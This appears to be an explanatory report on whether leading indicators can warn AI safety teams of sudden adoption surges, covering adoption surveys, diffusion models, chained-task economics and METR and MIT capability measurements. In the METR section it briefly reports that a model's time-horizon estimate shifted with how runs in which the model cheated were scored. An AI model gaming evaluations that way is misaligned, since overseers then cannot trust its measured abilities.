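# Leading Indicators of Sudden AI Adoption, and Whether They Can Warn Safety Teams

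## What an adoption tipping point is

An adoption tipping point is the point after which a technology's spread causes further spread, so use keeps rising even if the original cause goes away. Tipping points matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because some kinds of work may pass from people to AI within months. If certain measurements change before that happens, the people who build safeguards against AI's errors and misuse could get some warning.

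AI use can jump without a better model. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and it reached 100 million users within two months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites this figure. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), its makers said that little of it was new. Jan Leike, one of the researchers, recalled that the same basic models had been available through the company's API for almost a year. His colleague John Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed no large difference in raw ability, but that ChatGPT was easier to access and use. The team had added conversational data and adjusted the training a little, so the model was not quite identical.

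That figure doesn't show how much work ChatGPT was doing, because someone who used it once counts the same as someone who used it all day.

### Ability, availability, use and share of work

People often confuse four quantities: what a model can do, whether it is available in a usable form, how many people or firms use it, and what share of the work it does. In late 2022, capability barely changed, but availability increased suddenly and the number of users then rose. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when it measurably affects society. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

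The quantities can differ widely, as they do for computer and mathematical occupations in the United States. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in these occupations, based on 2023 ratings of whether a model could at least double a worker's speed. Actual work with Claude covered 33% of the tasks. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* reports that 77.6% of workers in these occupations used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026. Their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, puts the share of working hours with AI assistance at 15.1%. For all US workers in that quarter, the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts use at 39.2% of people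 in a given week and 6.3% of hours.

Even hours are only a proxy for the share of work AI does, because the economists ask people how long they actively used it. A programmer who gives a bug to an AI system and goes to a meeting reports a few minutes, though the AI may have written the whole fix. Someone who spends an afternoon discussing a paragraph with a chatbot, then writes it herself, reports several hours.

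Adoption rates also depend on the unit counted and the question asked, and a rate reported without both is nearly useless as a warning. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares three surveys from the end of 2025. They found that 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Much of the spread comes from firm size, since firms with at least 250 employees make up under 1% of US firms but employ more than half the workers. Size doesn't explain all of it, because *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, also weighted firms by employment, for nearly the same months, and found a rate of 32%. Allen suggests that the Census Bureau's questions may lead firms to report only substantial uses, and that the senior executives whose answers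 produced the 78% figure may feel some pressure to say yes.

Counts of adopters also don't measure how much adopters use AI. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues found in *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) that the amount of text ChatGPT produced for its large business customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had already signed up by June 2025, it grew almost fourfold, which accounts for about half of the total growth. New models came out during those months, so the figures cannot separate the effect of better AI from that of greater use of the AI that firms already had.

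People disagree about what the gap between AI's abilities and its use means. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) treats it as unused potential. It reports that 19% of active users on the company's paid Enterprise plan had never tried its data analysis tool, and that heavy users of the Plus plan used seven times as much of the models' reasoning as typical users did. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objected that OpenAI cannot see what people do with other companies' models, and that its figures do not establish an economic benefit. To the analyst Benedict Evans, quoted on Willison's blog (2026), talk of a gap looks like a way to avoid admitting that the product does not yet clearly fit what people want.

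The disagreement matters for forecasting because unused potential could turn into a surge at any time, whereas weak demand could keep the gap wide for years. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence for unused potential, based on use of the company's coding tool, Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of unattended work, roughly the top one in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models appeared. But the figure covers only the longest stretches in a single product, which was itself improving, and it fell somewhat after mid-January.

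### Task categories, AI share and flips

A *task category* is a kind of work narrow enough for people to adopt AI for it as a unit, such as fixing software bugs or translating manuals. Whole occupations are too broad. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the right scale by asking US workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they did, and which ones they used generative AI for. More than 20% of the workers used it in two-fifths of the detailed tasks, but no task had a usage rate above 70%. The economists call this pattern "widespread but shallow". People who do nearly the same work therefore differ a good deal in whether they use AI for it.

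Those are still counts of users. The *AI share* is the fraction of a task category's output that AI mainly produces, and a *flip* is a rise in that share from under 10% to over 50%. Programming with AI agents is the best-known candidate for a flip. The two thresholds are conventions, and deciding what AI "mainly" produced takes some judgement when a person and a model have rewritten each other's drafts. An earlier stage, *takeoff*, is the first sharp, lasting rise in adoption after a period of low use. A takeoff can level off at 20% without becoming a flip.

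Adoption can stay low for many reasons after a model becomes good enough. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on jobs, lists several, including cost, missing data, rules, managers' beliefs, workers' acceptance, and whether the output meets the standard that the next step in the work requires.

### The S-shaped curve and its odds

Adoption over time often traces an S. Everett Rogers, who studied how innovations spread, described a slow start, a rapid rise once a critical mass of people has adopted, and then saturation, as *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) recounts. The usual equation for this shape is the logistic curve, which gives the share *s* at time *t*:

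s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the midpoint, when the share reaches 50%, and k sets the steepness. The curve follows from ds/dt = k·s·(1 − s). The share grows in proportion to both s, the part AI already has, and 1 − s, the part still left. Growth is therefore slow at both ends and fastest in the middle.

Odds make the curve easier to work with. The odds of a share s are s/(1 − s), the AI-made output divided by the rest, so a share of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. On a logistic curve the odds equal e^(k(t − t₀)), so they multiply by the same factor every month and double every (ln 2)/k months.

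Suppose the AI share of some task category is 5%, which means odds of 1 to 19. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1, so the rise from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. If the odds double every two months, the rise takes eight and a half months. Starting from 10%, the odds need to grow only ninefold, which takes a little over six months. Even though the doubling time stays constant, the share grows faster in percentage points as it approaches 50%. It gains about 2 points in the month after it reaches 5% and almost 9 in the month before it reaches 50%.

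The doubling time is hard to estimate from real data. Bick and colleagues' hours-assisted series for computer and mathematical occupations, a rough substitute for an AI share, rose from 9.2% in the last quarter of 2024 to 15.1% in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, the odds double about every 22 months and the 50% mark is four and a half years away. But the series fluctuated in between, and was only 9.7% in the last quarter of 2025. At the pace since that quarter, the odds double every eight months and the 50% mark is 20 months away.

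Adoption may also level off below 100%. In the model in *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026), a tool can be worth using only some of the time, so partial adoption can be stable. This ceiling may not be visible in early figures. For example, suppose two task categories both start at 1%, but one is heading to 100% and the other to 40%. If the ratio of adoption so far to adoption still to come doubles every two months in each, the shares after four months are 3.9% and 3.7%, too close for a survey to tell apart. After eighteen months they are 84% and 37%.

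### Why a steep curve does not prove a tipping point

A flip is defined by how far and how fast a share rises, and a *tipping point* by what causes the rise. *What Do You Mean, 'Tipping Point'?* (2016), by the ecologists van Nes, Arani and colleagues, traces the phrase to studies of white residents' rapid flight from certain neighbourhoods of US cities in the 1950s. It proposes using the phrase wherever accelerating change, caused by positive feedback, drives a system to a new state. Positive feedback here means only that a change amplifies itself. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) likewise requires that change become self-perpetuating beyond a threshold, but allows tipping to be gradual or reversible.

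So the steepness of an adoption curve doesn't show whether there was a tipping point. Suppose the price of AI translation falls by the same amount every month, and most firms would switch at roughly the same price. Nearly all of them will switch within a few months of one another, and the graph will show a steep S, even though no firm influenced another. If the price stopped falling halfway through, adoption would stop rising too, whereas past a tipping point it would keep rising. Bochman adds in *Tipping points*, a set of course notes, that many kinks in curves are just ordinary exponential growth, which always seems to take off somewhere.

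The overall curve cannot show what is driving adoption, because learning, contagion and the benefits that users bring one another can all produce the same S-shape, as *Service adoption spreading in online social networks* (2017) points out. Finer data help a little. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) tested explanations against monthly records of home solar installations. If households had adopted at a constant rate without influencing each other, growth should have slowed from the beginning, but it did not, so this cannot be the whole explanation. If each household had waited until enough others had installed panels, early growth should have accelerated steadily, but the measured acceleration kept changing sign. For most task categories, nobody publishes the monthly AI share that such tests would need.

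In a Santa Fe Institute working paper, Lamberson and Page use a stricter definition, which requires a discontinuity between a system's present and future states. They also describe "contextual" tips, in which a gradual change in one variable produces a jump in another. For example, a slowly falling error rate could lead to a leap in adoption. Anyone looking for early warnings must hope for this pattern. But van Nes and colleagues note that although measurements can show beforehand that outside conditions are slowly weakening a system's present state, they give no warning when a sudden shock pushes a stable system into a different state.

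### Why safety teams want a warning

Harm from AI depends on how much people use it as well as on what it can do. Anthropic examined almost a million actions by AI agents, which are systems that can operate software tools on their own, and judged that 0.8% were irreversible. If that rate held, ten times as many actions would mean ten times as many irreversible ones and ten times as much to review, even if the model stayed the same. More use also creates more opportunities for misuse. Supervision habits change with experience too. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%, although they also interrupted it more often. A *deployment surge*, a rapid rise in the amount of work given to AI systems, can therefore strain safeguards whether or not a new model caused it.

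For some dangers, adoption is the wrong thing to track. Sarma and colleagues note that a dangerous capability in, for example, cyberattacks or biology can do damage before many people use it.

For the rest, safety teams need a *leading indicator*, a measurement that changes before adoption does, early enough to act on. Firms' own plans are a simple example. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of US firms expected to be using AI within six months, and Allen found that actual adoption matched that figure by the end of June. A year later, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the rate at 19.8% on 3 May 2026, a little below 22%, but the six months had not yet ended for the firms that answered last. These changes of a few percentage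 points in the share of firms using AI are much more gradual than a flip.

The *lead time* is the time between an indicator's alarm and the flip it predicts. The *response time* is how long a safety team needs to put a safeguard or a defence in place. An alarm helps only if the lead time is longer than the response time. If the odds of adoption double every two months, an alarm at a 5% share gives a lead time of eight and a half months, which is too short for a team that needs a year.

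## Why adoption can rise suddenly

The time it takes for the odds of adoption to double depends on why people adopt. Economists have studied three mechanisms that can produce a sudden rise. Many firms may find at about the same time that a technology has become worth its cost. Firms may copy one another. Or AI may become reliable enough to take over several linked steps of a job at once. Each mechanism has different signs to watch for, and only some of them make adoption lead to further adoption.

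### Firms that reach their thresholds together

In a threshold model, each firm adopts a technology when it is worth more to the firm than it costs. The economic historian Paul David used this idea in 1966 to explain why farmers in the American Midwest took so long to buy mechanical reapers, and he returns to the example in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (2003). A reaper saved harvest wages, but it cost the same on a small farm as on a large one. It therefore paid only above a certain acreage of grain, and a farmer with less had good reason not to buy one, even if he knew all about it. Farmers with more grain bought first. Others followed once wages had risen relative to the cost of the machine and Cyrus McCormick had improved his design.

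The share of adopters therefore depends on how widely the technology's value varies between firms. Suppose the logarithm of that value follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the cost halves every six months. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5, about two-thirds of firms have values between 0.6 and 1.6 times the median. The cost then has to fall by 47% to take adoption from 10% to 50%, which takes about 5.5 months. If the standard deviation is 1.5, about two-thirds of firms have values between 0.2 and 4.5 times the median. The cost then has to fall by 85% for the same rise in adoption, which takes about 17 months. The two cases differ only in how similar the firms are. As David points out, identical firms would all choose the same date, and adoption would go as fast as suppliers could install the equipment.

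So an observer should watch both the cost of AI work and the spread of the costs at which firms would switch. Early growth gives some indication of the spread. If the cost halves every six months, adoption takes a little over three months to rise from 2% to 10% when the standard deviation is 0.5, and ten months when it is 1.5. But this works only if the bell curve is roughly right. If a few firms would switch at a high cost and the rest would switch at similar, much lower costs, adoption will grow slowly for a while and then nearly all the remaining firms will switch at once.

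Adoption also depends on how firms expect prices to change. In David and Olsen's model, a firm that could already profit from a machine may still wait for a cheaper one. It buys only when a month's gain from using the machine covers a month's interest plus the expected fall in price over that month. For a system that costs $100,000, with interest at 5% a year, a gain of about $420 a month is enough if the price is steady. If the price is halving every six months, waiting one month saves almost $11,000, and the firm needs to gain more than that to buy now. A pause in price cuts can therefore set off a wave of purchases. This applies to up-front spending, such as the cost of building AI into a firm's own software, and much less to services that firms pay for by use.

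The cost that holds people back can also be attention. In *The Directions of Technical Change*, a worker uses an AI tool when an hour spent supervising it is worth more than an hour spent working without it. The tool produces a fixed mix of tasks, and its value depends on how well the mix matches what the worker most needs more of. The economists measure the mismatch as an angle. If c is the tool's capability and c* is the lowest capability at which a perfectly matched tool is worth using, the worker accepts mismatches up to an angle, in radians, of roughly

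φ ≈ √(2(c/c* − 1))

This approximation holds just above the threshold, where the angle grows very fast. A tool 1% above c* is worth using at mismatches of up to about 8 degrees, and a tool with twice the threshold capability is worth using at up to 60 degrees. The economists suggest that this fast early growth could help explain rapid cascades of adoption when a tool goes from "not quite good enough" to "just good enough".

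That step is weaker than it looks, because the number of worthwhile uses isn't always proportional to the angle. It is proportional if a job consists of two kinds of task. With three kinds, and possible uses spread evenly in all directions, the number grows only in proportion to the capability above the threshold. With more than three, it grows even more slowly at first. For adoption to rise suddenly, many possible uses must already lie close to what workers need. That may well be true, since developers design tools for tasks people want done, but it doesn't follow from the geometry alone.

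### Firms that copy one another

Firms in a threshold model need not influence each other. Research on adoption as a social process developed around a different case, hybrid corn, which American farmers began to grow on a large scale in the early 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), Griliches fitted logistic curves to its spread in each state and crop district, and described the differences between places by when the rise began, how steep it was and where it levelled off. His *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) attributed these differences to how profitable the seed was in each place. Sutch notes in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn* that the data were percentages of corn acreage. They are therefore closer to an AI share than to a count of users.

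The dates differed because seed companies had to breed varieties for local soils, climates and pests, and they went first where they expected the most profit. David observes that a single curve for all the states together would have risen much more slowly than the separate state curves. Flips could be hard to see in national figures for AI use for the same reason: if task categories flip at different times, their total can rise gradually throughout.

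Griliches gave no reason why adoption should follow a logistic curve. Edwin Mansfield, who studied how twelve innovations spread among firms in four industries, offered one in 1961. He supposed that firms learn about a new technique from firms that already use it. If firms meet at random, the number of meetings between users and non-users is proportional to s(1 − s), the share of users times the share of non-users, and the logistic equation follows. His data fitted the model well. Griliches (1998), in his introduction to *R&D and Productivity*, recalled that he was "not entirely happy" with curves in which adoption depends only on the passage of time. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried a model in which profitability drove adoption as the seed improved and its price fell.

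Pure imitation has trouble getting started, because at first there is nobody to copy. The usual remedy is the Bass model, named after the marketing scholar Frank Bass:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have adopted so far. The rate at which the rest adopt regardless of how many others have, for example because of advertising or the product's own appeal, is p. The coefficient q measures how much their adoption rate rises as F grows. Marketing scholars call p the coefficient of innovation and q the coefficient of imitation, though *The Bass Model*, a technical note, also uses the clearer terms external and internal influence. If p is zero, the equation is the ordinary logistic one, with q as its steepness. If p is above zero, imitation has more effect than innovation once F passes p/q.

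Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), and it predicted the size and timing of the sales peaks well. Van den Bulte and Joshi (2005), in *New Product Diffusion with Influentials and Imitators*, list earlier versions of the same equation from statistics, economics and sociology, including Mansfield's.

At its usual strength, imitation is too slow to cause a flip within months. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing notes, gives average estimates of 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and 0.38 to 0.53 for q. Read as yearly rates, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 take adoption to 10% after 2.3 years and to 50% after about 6.5, more than four years later. For imitation alone to take adoption from 10% to 50% in one year, q would have to be about 2.2, four to six times its usual value. A high q is possible, because news of a useful AI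 tool travels faster than news of a good refrigerator once did. But a claim that q is high would need separate evidence, and estimates of q from the early part of an adoption curve are unreliable.

The Bass equation also treats everyone as equally open to influence. Van den Bulte and Joshi split the population into influentials, who follow new developments and may or may not copy each other, and imitators, who only copy. Adoption can then dip after the influentials adopt and recover as the imitators follow, without any change to the product. Their version fitted 33 sets of adoption data better than the standard Bass model. A lull after early enthusiasm is therefore poor evidence that adoption has peaked. To judge whether imitation is contributing to adoption, an observer needs to know who adopts after whom, such as whether law firms start using AI to review contracts soon after their rivals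 or clients do.

### Work that succeeds only if every step does

AI can also go from nearly useless to useful over a short stretch, even if it improves smoothly, because a lot of work requires every step to be right. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows most, but not all, of a recipe's steps. The economist Michael Kremer analysed this kind of production in 1993 and named his theory after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

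If a task has n steps, and AI succeeds at each one independently with probability r, it completes the whole task with probability rⁿ. At 90% reliability per step, it completes a ten-step task 35% of the time. At 95% it does so 60% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. For a fifty-step task, the figures are 0.5%, 8% and 61%. In real work, a mistake doesn't always make the task fail, because a person or an AI system can notice it and fix it, but measured AI success does tend to fall as tasks get longer.

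Success rates don't settle whether a firm will hand over the work, because it also has to pay someone to check the results. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, put checking at the centre of their model. A firm can give AI a single step and have a worker check it, or give AI a run of consecutive steps and have the worker check only the last. Such a run, which they call a chain, needs fewer checks but fails more often. If one check takes time t, and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the expected time spent on the chain is

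t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

because the AI tries again until the result passes.

One example in the paper has two steps, which take a worker 6 and 8 minutes by hand (the paper doesn't specify a unit of time, so minutes are illustrative). Checking the final result takes 4 minutes. AI quality, α, runs from 0 to 1. The AI succeeds at the easy second step with probability α and at the hard first step with probability α¹¹. Below α = 0.5, the firm does everything by hand, in 14 minutes. From 0.5 to about 0.92, it gives AI only the easy step, and the expected time falls slowly to a little over 10 minutes. Just above 0.92, it gives AI both steps, and by α = 0.99 the work takes 4.5 minutes. Through most of that range, the division of labour stays the same as AI improves, until a small further gain changes it.

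The switch comes long before the AI is reliable. At that point the chain succeeds in only about 39% of attempts, but each failure adds just another 4-minute check. This result depends on the generous assumptions that the checker catches every failure, the AI costs nothing per attempt, and every attempt has the same chance of success. An AI system that has misunderstood a request will often misunderstand it again, so real firms probably need a higher success rate before they switch.

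Adoption also depends on the order of the steps in a job. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, a job has four steps, two of which suit AI. The firm uses no AI if the suitable steps alternate with the others, but hands both to AI if they are adjacent. Average scores across an occupation's tasks can therefore mislead, because they leave out the order. More useful indicators are how reliable AI is at the step that interrupts a long run of suitable ones, and how long the finished work takes to check.

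Some evidence suggests that firms use AI in this way. Demirer and colleagues combined records of AI use from Anthropic with O*NET, a US database of the tasks in each occupation, and found that AI-performed steps occur in consecutive runs far more often than they would by chance. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to perform them where it also performed the neighbouring steps. A language model put the O*NET tasks in order, but the runs also appeared in business processes whose order practitioners had documented. These findings fit the chain model, but because the data are snapshots, they do not show that any firm switched suddenly.

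*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a different mechanism. When AI takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which changes how much the firm would gain by automating those too. Firms may therefore automate several tasks at once, even though AI improves smoothly.

A further jump is possible where people already work with AI's help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat AI's advice as independent of what they already know, and so count the same information twice. Once AI is capable enough, it makes better decisions alone than a person does with its help. If the person and the AI know mostly the same things, this happens as soon as the AI is more capable than the person. Firms could then go straight from AI-assisted work to AI working alone. The model covers the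 quality of decisions and leaves out cost and liability, but it gives a reason to measure how well AI performs alone compared with how well people perform when they use it.

These jumps happen inside a single firm or job. They cause a sudden switch across a task category only if many firms reach their switching points at about the same time, so the spread of those points across firms matters as much here as it did for price.

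### Which mechanisms feed on themselves

Thresholds and chains can steepen the adoption curve even when no firm influences another, as in the earlier example of falling translation prices. With imitation, each firm that adopts makes others more likely to adopt.

Learning can create a similar loop without any copying. Suppliers of new machinery have repeatedly cut costs and improved designs as they gained experience, which they gain only if somebody buys the machines. David cites evidence of this from agriculture, manufacturing, transport and communications. Shared tools can have a similar effect. If one firm pays for a connector between an AI system and common accounting software and then publishes it, the next firm has less to build.

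This kind of feedback can turn a steep curve into a tipping point if firms are similar enough. In the earlier example, the firms' values had a standard deviation of 0.5. If each additional tenth of those firms to adopt cuts the cost for everyone by 18%, adoption climbs to about 17% as outside improvements slowly lower the cost. Each group of new adopters then makes the technology worthwhile for a slightly larger group, and adoption rises to 99% with no further outside improvement. Without the feedback, the same outside conditions would have produced only 5% adoption. When the standard deviation is 1.5, the same feedback never causes a jump and at most roughly doubles the steepness of the curve.

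This example assumes that firms react immediately to the current cost. In practice, they would need time to set up and test their systems, and that delay might give observers most of their warning.

Competition has more mixed effects. David sketches a case in which firms using a cheaper method earn higher profits and reinvest them. Their capacity grows faster than their rivals', so the new method's share of output follows a logistic curve even if no firm switches methods. This growth lasts only as long as the cost advantage. In his model with Olsen, automated firms produce more, and firms gain more from automating when the product's price is high. If the extra output lowers the price, the remaining firms have less reason to automate. Competition makes adoption truly self-reinforcing when lost sales push the remaining firms to adopt, and observers would have to check whether this happens in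 each industry.

Data are another possible source of feedback, because AI use can generate the data that developers need to improve it. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which data make automated tasks more productive and also allow new tasks to be automated. Where tasks can easily replace one another, data-rich tasks can attract investment, which produces more data and attracts more investment. But where the economy needs all of its tasks together, *Data-Driven Automation* finds that investment tends to go to the tasks with little data. Even when the economy ends up fully automated, the share of tasks done by people shrinks as a power law in the final stage, so each halving takes longer than the one before. This feedback can therefore speed up the automation of one category of tasks while the economy as a whole changes gradually.

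Self-reinforcing growth can also overshoot. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models technologies that raise one another's potential, as the transistor did for the rest of computing. When the model includes investment, supply and demand, too much investment or too strong a spillover between technologies produces chaotic booms and busts. The model reproduced such patterns in trading data for non-fungible tokens, a kind of digital collectible. Speculative collectibles are very different from contract review or software testing, so this is weak evidence about AI at work, but it is a reason not to assume that every self-reinforcing rise is permanent.

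### Why different causes leave the same curve

With a little algebra, David shows how closely thresholds and imitation can mimic each other. Suppose the value of a technology varies between firms according to a log-logistic distribution, which looks much like the bell curve used above once one takes logarithms, and the cost falls by a constant percentage each month. The share of adopters then follows an exact logistic curve. Its steepness is

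k = γλ

where λ is the rate at which the cost falls and γ is larger when firms are more alike. Mansfield's imitation model gives the same curve with k = q. The two are, in David's words, "observationally equivalent".

If the odds of adoption in a task category double every two months, k is about 0.35 a month. Imitation with a monthly q of 0.35 would produce that curve. A cost that halves every six months would also produce it, without any imitation, if the logarithms of firms' values had a standard deviation of about 0.6. Even perfect monthly data on the AI share could not show which explanation is correct.

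Outside knowledge can still make some of these causes unlikely. A monthly q of 0.35 is about 4.2 a year, eight to eleven times the usual estimates for consumer products. If reinvested profits were the only cause, the adopters' capacity would have to grow 41% a month faster than everyone else's, which is hard to believe for most kinds of work. A very fast rise is therefore more likely to come from similar firms crossing a threshold together, or from several forces acting at once.

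Records of individual firms would help more, especially if they included the date of adoption, the costs each firm faced and what its rivals and partners had already done. In a pure threshold model, firms adopt in order of how much they stand to gain. If firms also imitate each other, a firm's connections should affect when it adopts too. Even with these records, the evidence can be ambiguous, because connected firms are often alike and may reach the same decision independently.

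The test in the translation example, whether adoption continues once prices stop falling, works better for services that firms pay for by use than for systems they buy outright. With outright purchases, firms that were waiting for a lower price may all buy when the decline ends.

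## Whether AI ability at a task improves suddenly or gradually

AI that improves gradually can still suddenly become useful for a job that needs many steps to go right. It is unclear how often this happens, because two groups that measured how AI's success rate changes with task length got very different results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, finds that success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so a better model can start succeeding at tasks the previous one failed. Researchers at MIT find that success falls only a little with length, and that newer models do somewhat better at nearly everything. Safety teams may have months to react to rising ability in the kinds of work where METR's results apply, and years where MIT's do.

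### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the AI works on it.

The test that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the results. METR paid professionals to attempt the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks it lacked enough valid times and used an expert's figure instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. It usually runs each model six times on every task, then fits a curve:

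ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, α reflects the model's ability and β sets how steeply success falls with length. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. The horizon is the length at which p equals 50%.

Most employers want AI to succeed more than half the time, and horizons are much shorter at higher reliability. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Extrapolating a curve through those two points gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

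A model with a 50% average success rate can have very different success rates on individual tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the curve of success rate against task length therefore reflects differences between tasks of the same length. A single task can go from constant failure to constant success faster than the average suggests.

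### Results from the newest models

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest time horizon METR had measured doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, though with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

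The interval is so wide because the test had too few hard tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. In May 2026, METR began to warn that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June also depended on how METR treated cheating. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

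In November, METR updated its time horizon estimates with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

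The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

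### Ratings by experienced workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026), the MIT study, covered a much wider range of work. The researchers used GPT-4 to select O*NET tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote short, realistic examples of each task, with all the information needed to do it.

The researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Five of the models answered each example. A worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the five answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A 7 meant the answer met the minimum requirements and a manager would accept it without edits. An 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's answer, and a 9 meant it was better.

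The July 2026 version of the paper has more than 60,000 ratings covering 6,648 tasks. About 60% of the answers scored at least 7, 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. With each tenfold increase in task length, the log-odds of scoring at least 7 fell by 0.27, which lowers a 60% success rate by six to seven percentage points. In the same analysis of METR's original data, the log-odds fell by 1.08, four times as much.

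The best models of each period raised the success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates on short and long tasks rose by similar amounts. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a "rising tide", in contrast to the "crashing waves" that a steep curve would produce.

### Ten points a year and a doubling every 2.7 months

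Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of task the best models can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This is the same improvement as a rise of eight to ten percentage points a year, though it sounds far more dramatic.

The log-odds of success for the best models rose by 0.41 a year, enough to raise success on a task from 60% to about 69% in one year. The same gain can also be expressed as longer tasks at a constant 60% success rate. If the log-odds fall by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task length, a gain of 0.41 offsets about one and a half tenfold increases, so the tasks can be 33 times as long. That is about five doublings in a year, or one every 2.4 months. For the best models alone, the log-odds fall slightly faster with length, by 0.31 per tenfold increase, which gives the published doubling time of 2.7 months.

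With METR's slope of 1.08, the same yearly gain would have doubled the task length only every nine and a half months. A small improvement increases the task length more when the curve is flatter, so on an almost flat curve the doubling time would be very short even if AI had barely improved. This is why Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

METR's own figures have a milder form of this problem. Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are barely harder for AI. A model therefore needs to improve much less to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

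### Why the slopes differ

The subject of the work explains little of the difference. In the MIT data, the slope for computer and mathematical occupations is 0.29, almost the same as for all occupations together. The age of the models and METR's inclusion of very short tasks don't explain it either. Older and newer models in the MIT survey have nearly the same slope, and METR's slope is still 0.99 without the very short tasks.

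The form of the work is a more plausible explanation. METR's longer tasks often require an AI agent to write code, run it, find out what went wrong and try again, so an early mistake can ruin the later steps. The MIT examples each require one written answer. The MIT researchers excluded work that depends on opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people, which is where long tasks often go wrong. They themselves interpret a curve as steeper when longer tasks contain more steps that depend on one another.

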